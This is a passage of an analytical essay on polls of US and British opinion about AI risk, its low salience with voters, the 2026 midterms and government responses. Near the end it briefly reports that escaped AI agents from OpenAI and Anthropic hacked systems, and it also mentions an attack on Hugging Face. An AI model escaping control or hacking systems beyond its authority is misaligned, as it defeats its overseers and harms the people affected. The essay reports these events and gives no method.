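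Other pollsters found smaller majorities for slowing down. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be bad, and about a third gave neither answer. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the Associated Press poll mentioned earlier. Of the 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

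The number of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac asked about something AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be somewhat concerned about an unlikely danger. YouGov found that 41% were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, *will* end the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Roughly a quarter of Americans may expect extinction, while nearly three-quarters are uneasy about the possibility.

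### The same question, before and after

To find out whether the warnings changed anything, pollsters have to repeat an earlier question word for word. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI provide only a snapshot. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% has no earlier figure to compare it with.

Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm. An earlier release with the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 55% for March and 44% for April 2025. The share rose 11 points in the year before the warnings but did not rise in the six months that included them. The March poll interviewed 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the margin for a difference between two polls of that size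 is about 4.7. The true share could have risen by two or three points without Quinnipiac detecting it, but probably not by ten.

However, the question is a poor way to test whether a warning about extinction has worked. Someone who has just come to believe that AI might kill everyone within ten years may still find AI useful for planning meals, and may answer on that basis.

The Reuters poll, which is closer in time, found that the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But chance alone could produce a difference of about four points in samples of this size. Half of the September respondents were unsure or did not answer.

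YouGov reported rising concern about AI among Americans in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and, after a week of warnings, among Britons in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

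If warnings alone had caused the increase, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they heard fewer warnings or trusted them less. Liberals may also have been reacting to President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. At the end of 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. Opinion about the danger had begun to divide by party, which some people had feared a public warning would cause.

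Comparing different polls can be badly misleading. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The 64% in Labow's report is probably lower because the two organisations reached different people or offered them different answer choices, not because Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had reassured people.

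Even a clear rise between August and September would not show that the warnings caused it, because so much else happened in those weeks. Interviewing the same people again would reduce the problem by removing chance differences between samples. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this in June and July with 1,241 people, 93% of those it had interviewed in February and March. But other events between the interviews could still change people's answers. A better test would use a survey already under way on 8 September and compare people who answered just before Coxon's first post with people who answered a day or two later, since little else would have changed in that time.

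### Warnings and visible events

Many Americans were unhappy about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and most people CBS News (2026) surveyed in May expected fewer jobs. Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned.

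Opposition to data centres had even less to do with his warning. In March, Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, 72% agreed that electricity costs were one of theirs, 64% that water use was, and 41% that noise was. A resident who objects to the noise may vote for the same candidate as someone who fears superintelligence, but would be satisfied if the company built the data centre somewhere else.

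The warnings are harder to separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Most people in Engagious' summer focus groups had not heard of a similar incident, so most people probably did not know about the attack at the time of the Reuters poll in August. In September, news stories about the resignation often mentioned the attack, so many people must have learned of both at once.

In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Fear of AI acting on its own did not dominate public opinion, but a third is still a large share for an idea that most people knew only from films a few years earlier.

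In March, 74% of Americans already thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. So it is not surprising that in September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Most people seem to have noticed the September warnings. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be far more people than most campaigns reach. The warnings probably helped by giving people who were already uneasy something specific to ask for. None of these polls can confirm this, since a majority had already called the pace too fast in May.

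### How much AI matters to voters

*Salience* is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked. A pollster who asks about AI has already brought it to mind, and people can easily answer "very concerned". Measures of salience compare AI with everything else people care about.

Every month, Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In April 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, and less than half of 1% did in every other month from January to July. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment", but only 1% gave that answer in July.

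AI ranks higher on other survey questions. When voters in Jain's report named their top two issues, 6% included AI. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

| What people were asked for | When | Share who named AI |
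|---|---|---|
| The country's most important problem, in their own words (Gallup) | January to July 2026 | 1% or less (technology in general) |
| Their two top issues (Jain) | May and June 2026 | 6% |
| Their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media) | June 2026 | Just over a third |

These results are compatible if people see AI as a future problem. Someone who struggles to pay the rent this month can expect AI to be a serious worry by 2031 and still not mention it to Gallup. In 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and concluded that they expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about, including their relationships and their children's chances of finding work. If so, AI could become important to voters through issues they already rank highly. But the foundation wants people to mobilise, and its claim that concern was "on the edge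 of breaking through" was a forecast that responses to Gallup's question did not support a year later.

In Jain's report, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked it there had other reasons.

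It seems strange to think AI will probably kill everyone yet care more about petrol prices. Some people may have said "likely" without meaning it, as people do in surveys. Others may believe it but think they can't do anything about it. In Fortune's report on the Associated Press poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the road he drives and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

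Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, after which opinion can change fast. He compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient, and that by then it might be too late to prevent the harm.

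### Why broad concern seldom changes policy

Politicians pay most attention to people who will change their vote, give money or turn up at meetings because of an issue. Suppose 73,000 of a district's 100,000 voters are concerned about AI, but only 2,000 would vote against a representative who ignored it. If 3,000 others would vote against the representative over the loss of a data centre that brings jobs, a representative who wants to keep the seat will support the data centre.

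In 2013, months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. A bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Few people opposed the bill, but many of those who did would vote on that issue alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions influence the outcome more than voters do. They expect American policy to favour the technology industry unless the public mobilises on a large scale, and point to the success of the cryptocurrency lobby. AI companies and investors have followed that lobby's example. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports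 candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such money is more effective on either side when the public gives AI low priority, because most voters won't punish a candidate for taking it.

Politicians and their staff also act on what they think voters want. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. A lawmaker whose staff think this way has little reason to spend scarce time on an AI bill, even if constituents would like one.

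### The midterm elections

The staff were largely right. A few days before the 3 November elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI entered the campaign mainly through data centres, which Fortune described as prominent in major races.

The Democrats won control of Congress, but their victory is hard to treat as a vote for slowing AI. Neither party had persuaded the public that it would handle the technology better. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 51% of the 3,554 adults surveyed in July agreed with neither party on AI policy. In late September, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared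 it would help China, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. That gave Democrats an opportunity, though many of those adults would have disapproved of his handling of almost any issue.

Some members of Congress had asked for action well before September 2026. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced AI for federal testing before release. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Both proposals came too early to be responses to Coxon. The September 2026 warnings may have made such proposals easier to defend, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so any effect of the election on federal law would come later.

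### Governments after the warnings

The speech that most resembles the warnings is Andy Burnham's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November. Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

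Concern about job losses and data centres would not have led a prime minister to talk about AI improving itself. Coxon and Amodei had both made that danger central to their warnings in September, so the warnings, or the research behind them, probably influenced the content of the speech. We can't tell how much they influenced the decision to give it. ControlAI had also been briefing British lawmakers privately for two years, which may have prepared them to take a public warning seriously.

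Burnham asked for much less than Coxon had suggested. A promise to keep humans in control does not require any company to stop training a model. Business Quarter also reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law.

Trump's position also shifted slightly. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in November, he said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). If the two countries did agree on limits, Trump's main objection to slowing down would be much weaker.

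The European Union responded more directly to events. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks by their escaped AI agents. Officials can investigate a hack by asking who knew what and when, but they cannot open an investigation into a 10% chance of extinction. Incidents may therefore lead to enforcement more easily than warnings do, while warnings are better suited to arguing for new laws.

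### Whether attention lasted

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who become enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They begin to realise what a solution would cost.
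4. They become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and interest declines.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began.

September 2026 looks like the second stage. Attention to a single warning faded quickly. Coxon's first post, for example, got most of its views in the first two days. Attention to the wider subject lasted longer. In late November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) still asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether it needed more regulation, which shows that pollsters were still interested, but not that voters were. Burnham's speech and the Commission's plans kept AI in the news into December. The cycle usually takes years, so three months is too short a period to conclude that AI is an exception.

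The third stage has hardly begun. When asked to choose, 73% of people in the Reuters poll thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% disagreed. That is a real trade-off, but it concerns what the country would give up. Pollsters have less often asked what people would give up themselves, such as a cheaper service or the growth of a pension that holds AI shares. Support for slowing down may shrink once voters are told what they would personally lose.

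Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it did not stay exciting for long. AI now fits the first two conditions but fits the third poorly, because companies keep releasing more capable models and new incidents can alarm the public again. If AI began to take large numbers of jobs, the first condition would no longer hold either.

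According to Downs, the laws and agencies that governments create at the height of public interest often keep working after that interest falls. The United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the agency was still writing rules long after most voters had turned to other issues. Campaigners therefore need to keep the public alarmed only until a law passes. For AI, that would mean well past the autumn of 2026, because Burnham's compact depends on negotiations in 2027 and the new Congress has yet to sit.
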